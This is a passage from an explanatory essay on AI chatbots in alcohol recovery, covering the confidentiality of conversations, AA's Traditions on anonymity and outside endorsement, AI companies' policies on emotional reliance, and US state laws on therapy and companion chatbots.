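A sponsor's promise to keep a secret rests mostly on custom. In *Cox v. Miller* (2002), an American appeals court let a conviction for killing two people stand after AA members had testified about what the defendant told them. A sponsor doesn't normally keep a word-for-word record, but a chatbot service may, and a court can demand that record, an employee can read it or a hacker can steal it. US federal rules specially protect the records of many addiction treatment programmes, but they generally don't cover an app that people download on their own.

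Companies have misused this kind of information. In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission accused Monument, an online alcohol treatment service, of passing users' health information to advertising platforms after promising to keep it confidential. The settlement banned the company from sharing health data for advertising.

Human helpers who use AI create the same problem. A coach who pastes a client's message into a general-purpose chatbot for help with a reply has sent it to another company, and Kim and colleagues give this as one reason to build such tools into the communities. *Technology Platform (Peer PLUS) Supporting the Work of Peer Recovery Coaches* (Coupe, Pater and colleagues, 2026) concludes that existing apps do not meet coaches' needs, which include informal messaging that complies with health privacy rules.

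### AA's Traditions

The last two of AA's Twelve Traditions, the principles that govern the fellowship, ask members to stay anonymous in the media and call anonymity the spiritual foundation of all the Traditions. Members also expect that nobody will repeat who was at a meeting or what they said there. Someone using a chatbot can easily break that expectation by accident. If Maria types that Jo relapsed while working as a school bus driver, she has given Jo's secret to a company without Jo's consent. An app that remembers conversations, or reads a user's contacts and location, could build up a list of a group's members without anyone intending it.

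Under other Traditions, AA does not endorse outside enterprises or lend them its name, refuses outside contributions, and keeps its work with newcomers non-professional. A company therefore can't sell an official AA sponsor chatbot or pay AA to supply companions for first meetings. It can use AA's public resources, such as meeting lists and phone lines. AA also publishes an app, Meeting Guide, that finds nearby meetings. So the Traditions allow a tool to direct people to AA, but the person who meets them there has to be a member acting on their own account. Secular groups don't follow the Traditions, so they have more freedom to build or endorse tools.

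### What developers and lawmakers require

The large AI companies now have policies on emotional reliance, though none described here is specific to addiction. In 2025 OpenAI said it judged ChatGPT by whether people got what they came for, not by how long they stayed. That October it added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models and estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users, over a million people, showed signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT. The version of its Model Spec published that month, a document on how its models should behave, says they should support a user's ties with other people. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, similarly allows Claude to give emotional support to someone who relies on it, while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of support.

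These are statements of intent by companies that also benefit when people use their products more. A model can follow them just by mentioning friends and family in a closing sentence, much like the standard referral that did worse in the veterans' trial. They also apply more directly to the companies' own assistants than to a sobriety app another business builds on the same model.

Illinois has one of the strictest laws. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act of August 2025 bars companies from offering therapy through AI, and covers services meant to improve behavioural health as well as mental health. Licensed professionals may use AI for administrative work and some other support, but it may not make therapeutic decisions or conduct therapy. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000. The act exempts peer support, but defines it as help from people with lived experience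 of mental illness or recovery, which a chatbot does not have. It also exempts self-help material that doesn't claim to be therapy. An app that finds meetings and explains the Steps could probably operate in Illinois, but one that claims to treat alcoholism could not unless a licensed professional provided the treatment.

Other states have focused on disclosure and crises. New York requires companion chatbots to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a human and to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts. A California law in force since January 2026 has similar rules on suicide and also requires reminders for minors to take a break. Utah limits when companies that run mental health chatbots can sell or share what users tell them, which more directly addresses the problem in the Monument case. None of these four laws requires companies to check whether their users are losing touch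 with other people.

AA is unlikely to fill that gap. Under its Tenth Tradition, it has no opinion on outside issues, so the largest recovery fellowship will probably neither recommend chatbots nor warn against them. Individual sponsors can do either, and a newcomer who already talks to a chatbot at night will probably hear about it from Jo first.
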